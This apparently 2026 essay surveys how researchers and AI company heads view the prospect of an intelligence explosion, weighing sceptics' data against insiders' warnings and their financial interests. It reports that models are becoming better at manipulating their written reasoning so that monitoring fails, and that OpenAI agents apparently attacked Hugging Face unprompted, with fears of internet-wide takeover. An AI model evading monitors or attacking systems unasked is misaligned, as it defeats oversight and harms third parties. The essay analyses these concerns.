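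In September 2026 Hinton briefed members of the US Congress. On 3 October he wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon, according to 董's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton, after ChatGPT showed how well a machine could handle language. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only years away. He has also written that he found it hard to accept that his life's work could be harmful, which had kept him from taking the arguments seriously. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. The project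 depends on the idea that intelligence doesn't have to come with autonomy, which Oren Etzioni used in 2014 to argue against the warnings. Bengio agrees that engineers could build intelligence without autonomy, but he thinks companies are choosing to build agents instead.

Stuart Russell's view has changed least. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* develops the argument he made in 2014 about badly specified goals. In it he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour, which would give the machines a reason to accept being switched off. In October 2025 he supported a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. That year he also said that the vast spending on larger models, without a comparable effort to understand them, had always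 seemed misplaced to him. He is therefore among the most worried of the original participants, but not among the most confident in today's methods.

### The remaining sceptics

In September 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks it is possible, but only in machines that learn how the physical world behaves, and he left Meta to start a company that builds them.

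In one argument, LeCun compares a large language model with a child. The model learns from roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the eyes, which also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people learn about the world. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still develop normal intelligence, so the number of bytes may not matter much.

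LeCun's other argument is that errors accumulate. If each word has a 0.1% chance of making an answer irretrievably wrong, a 10,000-word answer will be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because AI agents wrote very long arguments that were correct. They could notice mistakes and go back, especially when Lean rejected a step. LeCun's conclusion about human-level intelligence could still be correct, since a system can prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't and still be very bad at loading a dishwasher.

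Rodney Brooks made his scepticism easier to check by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, space travel and AI on 1 January 2018 and promising to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. He wrote that an AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048. He also expected AI's next big advance after deep learning to come between 2023 and 2027, and later accepted that language models were that advance, although he had expected something else. His cautious predictions about self-driving cars have proved much more accurate than the industry's promises. But the AI predictions on his original list are mainly about robots and conversation, and none cover proving theorems or making discoveries, where AI has advanced furthest.

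Andrew Ng still thinks that AGI is decades away and that fears of extinction are exaggerated. Etzioni offered a way to test such confidence in a 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review. He listed "canaries", advances that would warn that human-level AI was approaching. Two were fully self-driving cars and AI that could formulate its own learning problems, work that he said people still did almost entirely. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI does a growing share of AI research, though people still set the priorities. By Etzioni's test, human-level AI looks closer than it did in 2020.

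Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that language models extend patterns in their training data, fail unpredictably on unfamiliar problems and invent facts, and that making them larger won't fix these problems. He wants engineers to combine them with systems that follow explicit logical rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

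At the end of 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that no AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The proofs of 2026 show that AI has come further towards the second of these than Marcus's criticisms suggest. Because those proofs depend on Lean, a system of explicit logical rules, they also give some support to the combination he recommends.

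### Naam's measurements

In 2015, Ramez Naam argued against the warnings mainly on the basis of who was giving them. Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026, relies instead on data, much of it from the AI companies.

Naam now accepts that machines are superhuman at games and are becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics, where they can produce unlimited training examples and check every answer. He also expects AI to improve itself without people at some point, but doubts this improvement would keep accelerating, because he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also found the loop too weak, but they roughly estimated the shortfall at less than a factor of two.

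His main evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' performance on real research tasks between January and July 2026. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate reached 80% only on tasks of up to roughly 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period.

A success rate of 86% is less impressive when research requires many such tasks in a row. If an eight-hour job consisted of 32 quarter-hour tasks, and one failure ruined the whole job, an agent would finish less than 1% of these jobs unaided. Real agents do better because they can notice a failure and try again.

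Benchmarks give much longer times. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time. Extrapolating from Epoch's capabilities index gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times OpenAI's figure for its own research. Naam concludes that benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AI is to running a research project.

Some of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a follow-up from November, explains that METR counts how long a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times refer to its own specialists, Mythos's three hours could shrink to 18 minutes, close to OpenAI's figure. But when the follow-up compares OpenAI's and Google's data with estimates for newer models, it finds 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which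 are too large for a tenfold difference to explain fully.

Other evidence in November went against Naam, who had argued in September, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's own measure of AI capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

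Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the faster progress to higher spending. METR's finding is evidence that AI was speeding up research at one company. It doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic was also spending more. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

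### The prediction from inside the companies

The people who now predict most confidently that machines will out-invent researchers are often the ones building those machines. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development. This was only hypothetical in the 2014 article, but Pachocki gives it a rough date and says he has evidence, which is unpublished. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that its AI agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do.

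Pachocki says this worries him because OpenAI checks its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and that method has become less reliable. The models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He thinks no company has solved these problems well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI still directs its research towards self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay among the leaders.

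*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls this a contradiction. It argues that a person who says that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will only ever act on the first claim. It also objects to Pachocki's plan to solve the problem that nobody understands these systems by using an automated researcher that nobody would fully understand. The charge of contradiction isn't quite fair, since a company can want a rule for everyone and still refuse to stop alone. But the criticism of the automated researcher is serious, and Pachocki's answer that people should stay involved doesn't explain how they would check its work.

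Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined the calls for a slowdown that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet.

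He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democratic countries agree to limits on progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He doesn't want training to stop. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

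Amodei is worried about control but equally optimistic about discovery. In the same essay, he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain" and calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The disease forecast will be the easiest to check, although "could" makes it weak. Curing those diseases would require clinical trials and manufacturing, which AI has so far done little to speed up.

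Chan and colleagues are more careful about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent one. 董 reports that they use estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI, with central values between about 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means that progress feeds on itself. If AI did all AI research and the returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

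This doesn't directly contradict Naam, whose data describe research in which people still do much of the work. The two disagree mostly about how soon full automation could arrive. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the paper cites the rise to 26% in the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that AI completed entirely by itself. Whether a reader expects full automation soon will depend on whether they extend the trend or think the last part of the work is the hardest.

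### Expertise and interest

Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award now warn about AI, as do senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the complaint that the warnings come from outsiders is no longer accurate. Critics now object instead that some of the people giving the warnings make money from AI.

They have good reason to be suspicious. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft documents for a share sale when Amodei published his essay, and that Elon Musk, who replied "Dario is right", runs an AI company that had raised $20 billion. Warning that a product may soon outthink its makers also advertises it. The Straits Times reports that investors gave $650 million to a start-up pursuing self-improving AI. Quartz had already described an essay by Amodei from January 2026 as partly "a positioning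 statement".

Companies can also gain from regulation if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. In October 2023, Ng accused large technology companies of using fears of extinction to argue for laws that would damage competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. That is a good answer for Hinton, and a similar one works for Bengio and Russell, whose warnings don't depend on selling a commercial model. But it doesn't clear Amodei or Pachocki. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily tell what the company would have earned otherwise.

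The September paper has 22 authors, most of them independent of the companies. Four list a company that develops AI as an affiliation, and InfoCom reports that Pachocki, Horvitz and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark signed in a personal capacity. But listed affiliations can leave out commercial ties. The paper gives Dawn Song's affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, while the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) describes her as a vice president at Meta.

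Sceptics have financial interests too. LeCun's company will do better if investors believe language models are a dead end, and Ng invests in businesses that strict AI laws could hold back. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says people who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. His article carries a sponsor's message from Mechanize, a company that was hiring engineers to work on AI.

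Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes Amodei's worries at face value because the proposal can be criticised without questioning his motives. That is sensible for policy arguments, which anyone can examine, but it works less well for claims about what happens inside a company, where readers have to decide whether to trust the person making them.

An executive's admission that his company can't reliably monitor its models deserves more trust than his prediction that they will soon surpass people, because the admission could bring regulation and put off customers. Published data are better evidence than either. Naam based his best argument against an intelligence explosion on OpenAI's figures on short research tasks, which a company interested only in hype probably wouldn't have published. Anthropic has released less detail, and Naam says the company made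 METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report.

METR's investigators at least saw what they weren't allowed to publish. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi asks why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. They needed it because the companies had a financial reason to say it, and METR had much less of one. But METR's report covers only the recent past at a single company. Internal data can show how quickly research has been going, but even the people who understand a technology best can misjudge what it will do next, as Hinton did with radiologists.
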